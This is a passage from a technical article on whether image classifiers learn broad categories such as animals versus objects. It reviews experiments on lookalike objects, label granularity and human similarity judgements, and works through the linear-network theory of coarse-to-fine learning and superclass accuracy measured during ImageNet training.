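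This doesn't show that the networks group by life, because a cow-shaped mug shares much of its shape and texture with an ordinary mug. Using raw pixels alone, Bracci and colleagues could match lookalikes to their ordinary counterparts better than chance, but not to their animals. The two networks also favoured the animacy pattern at every layer, including the earliest, which respond mainly to edges and colours, as one would expect if simple visual features produced part of the result. These features are not the whole explanation, because the lookalikes were also close to objects from other sets. When the comparison left out matched pairs such as the two mugs, both networks still separated lookalikes from animals but not from ordinary objects.

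Texture doesn't seem to be the main cause either. When an image has the texture of one class and the shape of another, the ordinary AlexNet follows texture in about 57% of its decisions. The version trained on pictures with altered textures does so in about 23%, yet its results in the table are nearly the same as the ordinary version's.

A more serious problem is that fine labels reward a network for ignoring an object's resemblance to an animal. ImageNet has classes for coffee mugs, teddy bears and piggy banks, and to classify a mug with a cow's face correctly, the network has to discount the face. This could keep the cow-shaped mug among the mugs even if the network has no general category of non-living things. It explains less well why the butterfly earring ends up near a kettle.

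The last two rows of the table also show how much the grouping of lookalikes depends on training. After Duyck and colleagues trained AlexNet to put lookalikes and animals in one class, it grouped new lookalikes with the animals. CLIP, which learns from captions instead of fine labels, placed the lookalikes about halfway between animals and objects. A captioning program built on CLIP described the cow-shaped mug quite accurately as a coffee cup with a cow on it, but wrongly described another of the nine lookalikes as a large owl sitting on a table.

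### Pixels, matched shapes and untrained networks

One can also check whether raw pixels or basic visual features, which are too simple to contain a category, already separate animals from objects. If they do, finding the same separation in a network is weak evidence about what the network has learned.

In *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) used two sets of grey pictures in which shape gives no clue to category. The first has 32 pictures, half of them animals, with equal numbers of elongated and compact shapes in each half. The second has 54 pictures that combine six categories (animals, minerals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports equipment and tools) with nine types of shape. To check the design, they described each picture by GIST, a summary of how strongly edges run in each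 direction in different parts of the picture. They then trained a simple classifier on these summaries and tested whether it could predict the category of pictures with shapes it had not seen. It was right 37.5% of the time on the first set, where chance was 50%, and 10% on the second, where chance was about 17%. It predicted shape with 87.5% accuracy on the first set and 69% on the second.

They then compared four ImageNet networks with people's ratings of how similar the pictures were in category and in shape. In most cases, the first layer already correlated with the shape ratings. Correlations with the category ratings stayed near chance through most of each network and rose in the last few layers, to 0.34–0.42 on the first set and 0.24–0.37 on the second. In the final layer, the correlations for shape and category were about equally strong, so the networks had added category information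 without discarding shape.

This is better evidence than the cow-shaped mugs that a network goes beyond simple visual features, because the category structure appears only late. But a guinea pig still has fur, eyes and feet when its outline matches that of a squash. GIST measures none of these directly, and a classifier trained on so few pictures might have missed a simple feature that a network could pick up. The experiment rules out overall shape as the explanation for the split, but not the parts and surfaces that animals share.

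*Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks* (Verosky and Cheung, 2024), a conference abstract, reports a similar test with more pictures and a less favourable result. The test used greyscale pictures of round and elongated animals and objects, with 12 to 16 kinds of thing per category and 16 pictures of each kind. Software equalised low-level properties across the pictures. Two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and one on captions, distinguished animals from objects with 92% to 98% accuracy. As in Zeman and colleagues' experiment, the representations reflected shape first and category only towards the final layers.

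Verosky and Cheung then filtered the pictures to leave only the blurry, large-scale patterns or only the fine detail. People can still tell animals from objects in such pictures. The networks' accuracy fell to between 53% and 80%, where guessing would give 50%, and their representations grouped the pictures by round or elongated shape at every layer. The networks' ability to separate animals from objects therefore depended on visual features that the filters removed. This is some evidence against the networks having an abstract category of animals, but it isn't decisive, because a network that can no longer recognise a squirrel can't classify it as an animal, whatever categories it has learned.

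According to the same abstract, representations that grouped the animals together appeared in early layers, while those that grouped the objects together appeared in late ones. This favours visual similarity as the explanation, because animals probably look more alike than artefacts do. A violin, a bucket and a lorry, for example, have no common body plan.

Raw pixels offer little support for a broad category of living things. In *Self-Organising Map Representations Of Greyscale Images Reflect Human Similarity Judgements*, Gale, Davey and colleagues (2004) trained a small network without labels on 370 greyscale pictures of 70 kinds of thing, half of them living. The network arranged the pictures on a grid of 49 units so that similar pictures activated similar units. Pictures of one kind were about equally similar to each other for living and non-living things (average distances of 0.125 and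 0.127), although people rated the living kinds as more uniform. Animals, insects and sea creatures had fairly similar pictures within each kind, but fruit and vegetables did not. However, the experiment did not measure how far apart living and non-living things lie. The closest pixel baseline for that is Doimo and colleagues' clustering of raw ImageNet pictures, in which the two large clusters separated light pictures from dark ones.

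A network with random weights is a stricter baseline than pixels, because it processes the picture through the same layers as the trained network. Random layers preserve some of the similarity between pictures, so we should compare the trained network's score with the random network's score, not with zero. On CIFAR-100, the official superclasses stood out from shuffled ones only after training. This shows that training produces the structure, but not whether the structure comes from the labels or from how the pictures look.

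Image GPT, which was trained without any labels, formed nearly pure clusters of animals and of objects. A similar split in a classifier is therefore no reason to think the classifier has a concept of life.

Object size also emerges in this way, as animacy does, although ImageNet's labels don't include size. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* laid out AlexNet's second-to-last layer as a flat map. Animate and inanimate things separated along one direction of the map, and small and large objects separated along another.

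### What changes when the labels are coarser

The strongest sceptical claim about fine labels is that they damage the broad structure a network would otherwise learn. ImageNet labels each breed of dog separately, so training never rewards the network for treating all dogs alike. Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) tested this claim in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* by comparing two versions of Inception-v3, another convolutional network. One was trained on the usual 1,000 labels and the other on 308 everyday names such as "dog".

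The network with 1,000 labels placed dogs in several separate clusters, and its tree had no identifiable hierarchy. The tree from the network with 308 labels had three main branches: dogs, other natural things and artificial things. The natural branch contained mushrooms as well as fish and other animals, so it was closer to "natural" than to "animal". This network had no labels for "natural" or "artificial". Although the experiment counts against the usual ImageNet labels, it also shows a broad split emerging from narrower labels.

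Peterson and colleagues also asked people to rate the similarity of 7,140 pairs of pictures. The representations of the network trained with 1,000 labels explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 57% for the network trained with 308 everyday names. The researchers then trained the last block of each network further with labels from both levels. The network that started with the 1,000 labels explained 57% after everyday names were added, while the one that started with everyday names explained 41% after the 1,000 labels were added. The labels added last seem to have had the larger effect.

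These numbers warrant caution. The network with 1,000 labels was ready-made, whereas Peterson and colleagues trained the other from scratch, so the two may differ in more than their labels. They also mention that a different network trained only on the 1,000 labels had earlier matched human ratings about as well as their network with everyday names. The trees were judged by eye, which is a weak basis for saying that one has no hierarchy, particularly when the AlexNet of Huang and colleagues correlated clearly with WordNet after training on the same labels.

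In a smaller experiment, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, trained identical convolutional networks on 30 everyday classes, which belong to ten superclasses such as mammals, fruit and tools. A linear probe on the representations of a network trained only on the everyday labels identified the superclass of new pictures with 90% accuracy, against 93% for a network trained on the superclasses. Most of the superclass information was therefore present without superclass labels, though the probe's accuracy doesn't measure how prominent that information was.

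Coarse labels had other benefits. The network that learned superclasses first and everyday classes afterwards coped best with noise and blur, and it best predicted people's similarity judgements. So the broad groups can be almost fully readable in a network's representations and still influence the similarities between those representations less than they influence people's similarity judgements.

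*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) takes the sceptical case further. It compares a network trained on ImageNet's fine classes with one trained on only eight broad groups of them. For each of 1,854 kinds of object, it measures how well the object's similarities to all the others agreed with human judgements. The network with eight labels agreed better in every semantic category, so the improvement is not limited to a category such as animals, where one broad distinction might account for most of it. The fine-class network's lack of an advantage in any category is more surprising than coarse labels producing coarse structure, because people make fine distinctions too.

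### Why human judgements and WordNet can give different answers

Muttenthaler and colleagues directly measured how well networks agree with people. They showed 473 volunteers sets of three pictures and asked which was the odd one out. A network picks the odd one out by finding the two pictures with the most similar representations and rejecting the third. Random guessing scores 33%. Some sets required a judgement between broadly different categories, some required fine distinctions within a category, and some tested whether the network could find the boundary between two classes.

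Networks that had not been trained on human similarity scored between 36% and 57% on the broad judgements, while individual people agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. A vision transformer trained as a classifier scored lowest, and DINOv2, which learns without labels, scored highest. The order was nearly reversed on class boundaries, where a larger transformer classifier reached 94%, above the 89% that people scored.

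This pattern makes sense if the networks have learned little beyond separating classes. Cross-entropy rewards them for separating a lizard from both a leaf and a dog, but it has no term for whether the lizard should be nearer to the leaf or the dog. A network close to neural collapse would separate classes very well but do no better than chance on the broad judgements. The comparison with DINOv2 is weak evidence that classification labels are part of the problem, because the two networks also differ in their training data.

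One network scores only 36% on broad judgements while other classifiers correlate with WordNet at 0.5 or 0.6, partly because these are different networks and different tests. The correlations mostly used class means, while the odd-one-out task uses single pictures, so a green background can decide the answer. A correlation of 0.56 also allows for many departures from WordNet, such as placing lizards near leaves.

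A network can also contain a distinction without giving it much weight. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for greenness and one for being an animal. A lizard is (5, 1), a leaf is (5, 0) and a dog is (0, 1). A linear probe can separate the animals from the leaf perfectly using the second number. But the lizard is 1 away from the leaf and 5 away from the dog, so the network picks the dog as the odd one out. Multiplying the second number by ten adds no information, but it moves the lizard to 10 away from the leaf while keeping it 5 away from the dog, so the network picks the leaf instead.

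Muttenthaler and colleagues begin with a very similar step. They took SigLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, and fitted a single linear transformation of its representations to human judgements. This raised its accuracy on a standard odd-one-out test to 61.7%, close to the limit of 66.7% set by disagreement between people. A linear transformation can only reweight and mix what is already there, so SigLIP must have contained most of the structure needed. They then used the transformed network to generate judgements about ImageNet pictures and trained other networks on them, raising those networks' scores on broad judgements to between 66% and 69%. The human score was 62%, so the networks matched the majority answer more often than individual people did. This second step changed the networks' weights, so it can't show how much of the structure they had before.

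Research from 2026 has mostly confirmed the gap. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, nine networks with this extra training matched people's odd-one-out choices 57.9% of the time, versus 48.0% for the originals. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports that large vision models generally match people's judgments less well on broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, than on fine visual similarity.

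*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports that people's odd-one-out choices depend on what else they have just seen. In one example, people who also saw a picture of a deer chose a canoe as the odd one out, whereas a model that ignored the deer chose a dog. Models that took the extra picture into account predicted people's choices better, both among ordinary networks and among those already trained on human judgements. Some of the disagreement about broad categories may therefore come from comparing a network's fixed distances with human judgements that shift with context.

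## Why gradient descent can learn coarse distinctions first

Long before anyone trained a classifier on ImageNet, psychologists studied how infants and children generally separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, before finer ones, such as birds and fish. In 1993, David Rumelhart and Peter Todd introduced a neural network that learns facts about such categories. Its input units stand for items, such as a canary or a rose, and its output units for properties, such as "can fly" or "has petals". Timothy Rogers and James McClelland later tracked the hidden layer of a similar network, the layer between input and output, during training. Its representations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items, a pattern known as progressive differentiation.

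Researchers could not tell from simulations alone which features of the data or the network made networks learn coarse distinctions first. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived this pattern mathematically for a simpler network in *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks* (2013) and extended the theory in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019). Their result is the usual theoretical explanation for coarse-to-fine learning, but it doesn't apply directly to classifiers trained on fine labels.

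### How a linear network learns one mode at a time

The network has two layers of weights, *W*₁ and *W*₂, with no nonlinear function between them, so its output for an input *x* is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. The input is a one-hot list that identifies an item, and the target is a list of the item's properties. In one simulation, Saxe and colleagues used four items and seven properties in the following pattern (the names of the properties are illustrative):

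| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table is also, up to a constant factor, the input–output correlation matrix, which is the average of target times input over all items. Singular value decomposition expresses this matrix as a sum of modes, each linking a pattern across the items to a pattern across the properties. A mode's singular value *s* measures how much of the matrix that mode accounts for.

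We can find the singular values here by counting shared properties. Each item has three properties, the two animals share two of them, and an animal and a plant share one. For the pattern that gives animals +1 and plants −1, *s*² is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For the pattern that separates only the canary from the salmon, it is 3 − 2 = 1. For the pattern that treats all four items alike, it is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7.

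Suppose the two layers transmit a mode with strengths *p* and *q*. Gradient descent on the squared error, with small steps, changes them according to

τ d*p*/d*t* = *q*(*s* − *pq*) and τ d*q*/d*t* = *p*(*s* − *pq*),

where τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. The term *s* − *pq* is the part of the mode that the network hasn't learned yet. If *p* and *q* both start small, they stay roughly equal, and the overall strength *m* = *pq* follows

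τ d*m*/d*t* = 2*m*(*s* − *m*).

At first *m* is close to zero, so the mode barely grows. It then speeds up and finally levels off at *s*. The exact solution is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

*m*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*m*₀),

where *m*₀ is the initial strength. Going from a small value ε to within ε of *s* takes about (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε). Apart from the logarithm, the learning time is proportional to 1/*s*, so the network learns strong modes first.

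A network with a single layer of weights follows τ d*m*/d*t* = *s* − *m* instead. This equation lacks the factor *m*, so every mode approaches its final strength at the same relative speed. The table gives the time each mode takes to reach half its final strength, starting from a strength of 0.0001.

| Mode | *s* | Two layers of weights | One layer of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items alike | 2.65 | 1.92τ | 0.69τ |
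| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 2.82τ | 0.69τ |
| Canary versus salmon, oak versus rose | 1.00 | 4.61τ | 0.69τ |

At 3.5τ, the two-layer network has learned 91% of the animal–plant mode but 10% of the canary–salmon mode. An item's position along a mode in the hidden layer is proportional to √*m*, so at this point the canary and salmon are about a third as far from each other as from the plants.

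As a side effect, the network temporarily predicts that salmon can fly. The mode in which all items are alike and the animal–plant mode each add 0.25 to this prediction, and the canary–salmon mode later subtracts 0.5, so the prediction rises to about 0.43 before falling to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. A classifier would make the equivalent error by confusing the salmon with the canary, which is in the same superclass.

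The result extends to larger trees. Saxe and colleagues generated each property by assigning +1 or −1 to the root of a tree, then flipping the sign with a small probability along each branch down to the items. They proved that broader distinctions have larger singular values in such data. With four items split into two pairs and a flip probability of 10%, items in the same pair have a similarity of 0.64 and items in different pairs have a similarity of 0.41. The broad distinction then has a singular value proportional to √(1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.41), or 0.91, compared with √(1 − 0.64), or 0.6, for the fine ones.

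Networks do not always learn broader distinctions first. Saxe and colleagues constructed similarities between items in which an intermediate level, such as "bird", has larger singular values than "animal", because the intermediate categories are strongly opposed to one another. A category must also have enough shared properties to stand out from the noise. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the network can detect a category of 40 items that share 40 properties, but not one of 30 items that share 30.

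### What the derivation assumes

The theory's most obvious simplification is that it assumes a linear network. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli compared its predictions with the learning curves of a network that had a nonlinear function, tanh, in its hidden layer. The network learned 32 items from a five-level tree, each with 1,000 properties, and its modes grew in the predicted order and at similar times to those predicted. They warn that the agreement probably depends on the problem. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the theory towards networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, by calculating the dynamics of linear modules.

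The derivation also needs small initial weights. If a network starts with large weights or has already learned a lot, the modes can interact, and the layers can start with unequal strengths. The solution then no longer describes how the network learns. Finally, the learning rate must be low enough that the weights change little during one pass through the data.

Some evidence suggests that small initial weights are also the better model of human learning. In *Learning Dynamics of Semantic Knowledge in Humans and Neural Networks*, Rubruck, Saxe and Summerfield (2023) asked 49 adults to learn three properties for each of several kinds of planet. They learned the most general property fastest, and networks with small initial weights matched their answers most closely. But the most general property applied to every planet, so learning it didn't require telling planets apart. Participants also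 learned the intermediate properties better than the specific ones, which is stronger evidence for coarse-to-fine learning.

For image classifiers, the most important assumption is that the inputs are whitened, meaning that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. In the small dataset above, this makes all the inputs equally different from one another, so a canary's input is no more like a salmon's than like an oak's. Pictures don't fit this assumption, because some are much more alike than others.

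### Hierarchies in the targets and in the inputs

In the data of Saxe and colleagues, the targets specify that canaries and salmon can both move. No target contains the word "animal", but the network still learns the grouping from the properties that animals share. One-hot labels contain no shared properties, so a classifier trained on them can learn a hierarchy only from similarities between its images.

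Progressive differentiation in this example depends on the three shared properties. Deleting them from the table leaves four rows, each with a single 1, which are the one-hot labels for four classes. All four singular values then equal 1, so a network with whitened inputs learns every distinction at the same speed.

In the *Supplementary Information* to their 2019 paper, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli suggest that one could think of their network's input as the output of an ordinary image-recognition network. Their network then has to learn relations between items "that are unrelated to perceptual similarity". This is a sensible way to study how people learn facts about things they can already recognise, but it can't explain how the image-recognition network came to group its classes.

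They did consider correlated inputs in special cases. In one, a network had to report how much wider than tall a rectangle was. When width and height were strongly correlated, the rectangles differed mostly in size and little in shape, and learning was slow. Large variation in the relevant direction made learning faster. A linear network trained without labels to reproduce its input also learned directions with more variance first. This fits the earlier finding that Image GPT separates animals from objects without labels. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* analyses more generally how the statistics of a linear network's inputs affect what its outputs become sensitive to, for any training objective.

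Rogers and McClelland found in simulations that progressive differentiation still occurs when the inputs are correlated. But their targets were still lists of properties, so the hierarchy was in the targets as well as the inputs. For classifiers, we need an example in which the hierarchy comes from the inputs alone.

### A worked example with one-hot labels

Take four classes: dolphin, deer, ship and tractor. To keep the calculation short, let each class have a single input, its class mean. The class mean has a shared part that is +*a* for the animals and −*a* for the vehicles, and a private part *b* that no other class has:

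| Class | Shared part | Private parts |
|---|---|---|
| dolphin | +*a* | *b*, 0, 0, 0 |
| deer | +*a* | 0, *b*, 0, 0 |
| ship | −*a* | 0, 0, *b*, 0 |
| tractor | −*a* | 0, 0, 0, *b* |

Because the labels are one-hot, the input–output correlation matrix lists the class means, up to a constant. The dot product of a class mean with itself is *a*² + *b*². Its dot product with the mean of the other class in the same superclass is *a*², and its dot product with each mean in the other superclass is −*a*². The squared singular value *s*² for the pattern that separates animals from vehicles is therefore (*a*² + *b*²) + *a*² + *a*² + *a*² = *b*² + 4*a*². For the pattern that separates the dolphin from the deer, it is (*a*² + *b*²) − *a*² = *b*². The ratio of the singular values is √(*b*² + 4*a*²) to *b*, which is √5 to 1, or about 2.2, when *a* = *b* = 1.

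While the weights are small, the network's output barely affects its updates, and each mode grows like e^(2*st*/τ). The mode for animals versus vehicles therefore starts growing about 2.2 times faster than the mode for dolphin versus deer, even though the labels don't connect dolphins with deer.

This is an argument about early training. With unwhitened inputs, the full equation for a mode is

τ d*m*/d*t* = 2*m*(*s* − *vm*),

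where *v* is the variance of the inputs along that mode. As *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* sets out, *s* determines the speed and *s*/*v* the final strength. (The *Supplementary Information* multiplies the speed by *v* as well, but this doesn't follow from its own starting equation.) In our example, the coarse mode reaches half its final strength at 1.88τ and the fine modes at 4.61τ. By the end of training, the network separates all four classes perfectly, so the example predicts an order of learning and not a lasting preference for superclasses.

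Real pictures of one class differ from one another, and these differences rarely align with the modes, so the equations no longer separate into one per mode. Only the argument about early growth still holds. Whitening real pictures may also fail to remove every correlation between class means, because it equalises the variation over all pictures, including that within each class.

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy instead of squared error, but this changes little at the start. When all logits are close to zero, the softmax gives each of the four classes a probability of about 1/4, so the error signal is roughly the one-hot target minus 1/4. Subtracting 1/4 from every target entry removes the mode in which all classes are alike and leaves the other modes unchanged.

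The coarse mode's advantage grows with the number of classes. If *K* classes split evenly into two superclasses, its singular value is √(*b*² + *Ka*²). With 1,000 classes and a shared part *a* one tenth as large as the private part *b*, this is 3.3 times the value for the fine modes. A feature that is weak in each image can therefore dominate early training if enough classes share it.

The order doesn't require a hidden layer either when the inputs are correlated. A network with one layer of weights follows τ d*m*/d*t* = *s* − *vm*, so a mode approaches its final strength at a rate proportional to *v*. With *a* = *b* = 1, *v* is 5 for the coarse mode and 1 for the fine ones, so this network learns the coarse mode five times faster. Saxe and colleagues' contrast between deep and shallow networks applies to whitened inputs. The coarse-to-fine order that Malashin and colleagues measured on ImageNet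 therefore doesn't show that depth is the cause.

### When classes share a background

Nothing in this calculation depends on the shared part having anything to do with animals. Suppose most pictures of dolphins and ships have a blue background, while most pictures of deer and tractors have a green one. We add another number to each class mean, +*c* for blue and −*c* for green. The mode for blue versus green has the singular value √(*b*² + 4*c*²), and the mode for animals versus vehicles keeps √(*b*² + 4*a*²). With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, the two-layer network learns them as follows:

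| Mode | *s* | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| Blue versus green background | 4.12 | 0.95τ |
| Animals versus vehicles | 2.24 | 1.88τ |
| Remaining differences | 1.00 | 4.61τ |

The network now learns the background first. Until the second mode grows, it can't distinguish a dolphin from a ship or a deer from a tractor, and each of these pairs contains one animal and one vehicle. If it picks at random within a pair, it gets both the fine class and the superclass right half of the time. Once it learns to separate animals from vehicles, it can identify all four classes, because each has its own combination of background and superclass. Superclass accuracy and fine accuracy therefore rise together.

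Without the background, the same kind of network would pass through a stage where it always got the superclass right but guessed between the two classes inside it. Both networks learn a broad grouping first, but only the grouping learned without the background matches the taxonomy. Saxe and colleagues call groupings like the background "cross-cutting structure" and give the example of male and female, which links animals and plants across the hierarchy.

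How often real backgrounds dominate has to be measured. In their test with whited-out scenery, Huang and colleagues examined finished networks, but a background could matter more in the first few epochs, when the strongest shared features have the largest effect. Fur, colour or straight edges could also play the same role as backgrounds.

### What fine labels add in a nonlinear network

Hong, Cui and colleagues developed a theory of what a nonlinear classifier trained with cross-entropy learns when the same pictures have either fine or coarse labels. They presented it in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) and *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024). Label granularity means how specific the labels are.

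In this model, each picture consists of patches, and the two superclasses each contain *k* fine classes. Some patches show a common feature of the superclass, such as the shape of a cat's ears. About as many show a feature specific to the fine class, and the rest are noise. The training pictures are "easy" because they contain both features. "Hard" test pictures lack the common feature and contain distracting patterns.

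With coarse labels, the common feature appears about *k* times as often as any one specific feature. The neurons that detect it grow about *k* times as fast and soon classify the training pictures correctly. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then small, so the network learns little else. Its detectors for the specific features remain very weak, and it often fails on hard pictures. With fine labels, both features are equally frequent within each class, so their detectors grow at similar speeds. The network learns both and assigns hard pictures to the right superclass with an error rate close to zero.

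So fine labels are enough for this network to learn what the members of a superclass have in common, but they don't make it learn the common features first. This differs from the linear example, probably because Hong and colleagues gave every fine class its own set of neurons. In the linear network, all classes use the same hidden layer, so updates from dolphins and deer add up along the feature they share. Ordinary classifiers share almost all of their layers between classes, so the linear example is more realistic on this point. The theory of Hong and colleagues does include a nonlinearity and separate patches, but it also fixes the output weights and assumes that all features are equally strong and uncorrelated.

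Their experiments support the claim that fine labels can help with coarse tasks, within limits. They trained ResNets on iNaturalist, a dataset of plants, animals and other organisms with a biological taxonomy, and then trained them further to recognise its 11 broadest groups. Error on the 11 groups fell as the initial labels became finer, up to about 1,000 classes, and then rose. Random labels gave the worst results. Labels from automatic clustering worked better when the clusters stayed inside the 11 groups than when they could cross them. Fine labels apparently help when they direct the network to visual features that also matter for the superclass, not simply because there are more of them.

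Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, examined when this benefit appears. They split the cross-entropy loss on fine labels into two parts:

fine loss = coarse loss + loss within the superclass.

The coarse loss is −log *P*, where *P* is the total probability that the network gives to the correct superclass. The within-superclass loss is −log(*p*/*P*), where *p* is the probability of the correct fine class. The earlier husky picture's total loss of 0.36 is entirely within-superclass loss if the remaining probability goes to "beagle", and entirely coarse loss if it goes to "motorcycle".

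Training on fine labels therefore also trains the network on the superclasses. But the same equation holds for any grouping of the classes, including a size-matched random one, so the loss does not favor the real taxonomy. Any preference must come from some groupings being easier for the network to separate than others, as in the background example.

Pirovano and colleagues tested different ways of grouping classes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. They used cats, dogs, cars and trucks. Small networks trained on the four fine labels never separated animals from vehicles better than networks trained directly on those two groups. But the networks trained on fine labels were consistently better at separating cats and trucks from dogs and cars. The explanation is that wheels or paws are enough to separate animals from vehicles, so learning to tell cats from dogs is extra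 work. For the mixed groups, a network needs most of the boundaries between the fine classes anyway.

In most tests with small networks, fine labels helped when there were few training pictures relative to the number of weights and hurt when there were many. AlexNet, which has far more weights, showed a partly reversed pattern that the researchers could not fully explain. Across the architectures tested, however, fine labels helped more with the mixed groups than with animals and vehicles. An improvement in coarse accuracy from fine labels is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a natural hierarchy, because the improvement can be largest when the groups cut across that hierarchy.

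## Detecting superclasses from accuracy and gradients during training

According to the linear theory, a classifier should separate a superclass from the others early in training if the members of that superclass look alike. Malashin and colleagues tested this on ImageNet using only the networks' answers. They trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and MobileNet-V3 (a compact convolutional network) from random weights on the 1,000 fine labels, and scored their answers on the validation images at each epoch.

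### Scoring the same answers three times

The method maps the network's highest-scoring fine class to one of the chosen superclasses by following the WordNet tree upward. If the network classifies a malamute as a husky, the prediction is wrong at the fine level but correct at the superclass level, because both are animals. The method then scores the same predictions using random groups of the same sizes as the superclasses, which may put malamutes with teapots and huskies with trucks.

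Training uses neither the superclasses nor the random groups, so fine, superclass and random-group accuracy are all measured on the same run of the same network. If superclass accuracy rises sooner than random-group accuracy, a difference in training can't be the reason.

The method uses only the top answer, so it discards some information. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.3 for "moped", 0.25 for "tabby", 0.25 for "Egyptian cat" and 0.2 for "lynx". The top answer is a man-made object, although the network gives animals a total probability of 0.7. Pirovano and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the fine probabilities in each superclass. Early in training, when a network spreads its probability over many classes, using only the top answer probably underestimates what the network has learned about superclasses.

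### What a random grouping scores

Random-group accuracy follows almost entirely from fine accuracy. Let *a* be the fine accuracy and *p* the share of pictures that belong to a given group. A correct fine answer is always in the correct group. A wrong one gets there only by luck. The picture belongs to a particular group with probability *p*, and because the grouping ignores which classes the network confuses, the wrong answer also belongs to that group with a probability of about *p*. Both happen with probability *p*², and adding this up over the groups gives

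random-group accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) · Σ*p*².

For groups of 522, 398 and 80 classes, Σ*p*² is 0.522² + 0.398² + 0.08², or about 0.437. A network with 50% fine accuracy therefore scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.437, or about 72%, on three arbitrary groups. At 79% fine accuracy, the formula gives 88.2%.

The formula slightly overstates the chance rate, because a wrong answer can't be the correct class. This hardly matters with 1,000 classes. With the 20 groups of five in CIFAR-100, a random mistake has a 4 in 99 (4.0%) chance of falling in the correct group, while the formula gives 5%.

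Malashin and colleagues found that the formula fits their measurements well except at the very start of training. An untrained network may give nearly every picture the same answer. It then scores about 52% if that answer is in the group of 522, or 8% if it is in the group of 80. The average over many random groupings is still 44%, but a single grouping can give a score far from that.

The share of mistakes that fall within the correct superclass is superclass accuracy minus fine accuracy, divided by the fine-class error rate. The last column of the table lists this share for all four networks.

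| Network | Fine accuracy | Superclass accuracy | Random-group accuracy | Mistakes inside the superclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 97.7% | 87.6% | 89% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 96.3% | 83% | 88% |
| Vision transformer | 75.6% | 97.1% | 86.3% | 88% |
| MobileNet-V3 | 75.6% | 97.2% | 86.3% | 89% |

By chance, 44% of mistakes would stay inside the correct superclass. The actual share is nearly the same for all four networks, although their fine accuracies differ by up to nine points. A measure that uses only the mistakes is therefore easier to compare between networks than superclass accuracy, which rises with fine accuracy under any grouping. *Making Better Mistakes* uses a more detailed measure of this kind. For each mistake, it finds the lowest point in the tree above both the correct and the predicted class, then averages the heights of these points.

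### How much earlier the superclasses come

To compare learning speed, Malashin and colleagues divide the accuracy at each epoch by the highest accuracy the network reaches under the same grouping. They call this relative accuracy and count the epochs until it reaches 95%. ResNet-50, trained for 200 epochs, needed 6 with the three large superclasses and 64 with the random groups.

The gap doesn't depend entirely on the split between animals and artefacts. Malashin and colleagues repeated the count with smaller groups and with pictures of animals only:

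| Pictures | Number of groups | Epochs, real groups | Epochs, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 6 | 64 |
| All | 7 | 25 | 109 |
| All | 72 | 31 | 114 |
| Animals only | 2 | 6 | 46 |
| Animals only | 3 | 12 | 96 |
| Animals only | 4 | 13 | 105 |
| Animals only | 7 | 20 | 109 |
| Animals only | 8 | 25 | 114 |
| Animals only | 18 | 48 | 114 |

The animal rows are the most informative because every group in them consists of animals with broadly similar parts. The network still learns the real groups first at every level, but their lead shrinks as the groups get smaller, from about eight times faster with two to four groups to 2.4 times faster with 18.

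Smaller groups take longer partly because of arithmetic. The random groups also take longer as they shrink, going from 46 epochs to 114, because Σ*p*² falls and random-group accuracy approaches fine accuracy. So the order within the real-group column is weaker evidence for coarse-to-fine learning than the difference between the real and random columns.

The 72 groups are a check on human choices because Malashin and colleagues took them unchanged from one level of the WordNet tree. For most of the other rows, they merged some categories by hand to keep the groups similar in size. The 72 groups vary widely in size, and a few large ones make high accuracy easier to reach, which may be why this set took fewer epochs than the 18 animal groups. ResNet-18 needed 31 epochs for the 72 real groups and 88 for the random ones. The larger network, measured against its own higher peak accuracy, was no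 faster at superclasses and slower at everything else.

The exact ratio of 6 to 64 depends on the training schedule. The learning rate fell along a cosine curve over the 200 epochs, and fine accuracy typically keeps improving as the learning rate falls, so a shorter schedule would probably reduce the 64. Malashin and colleagues also acknowledge that the transformer's training was far from optimal, though its superclass accuracy rose early too.

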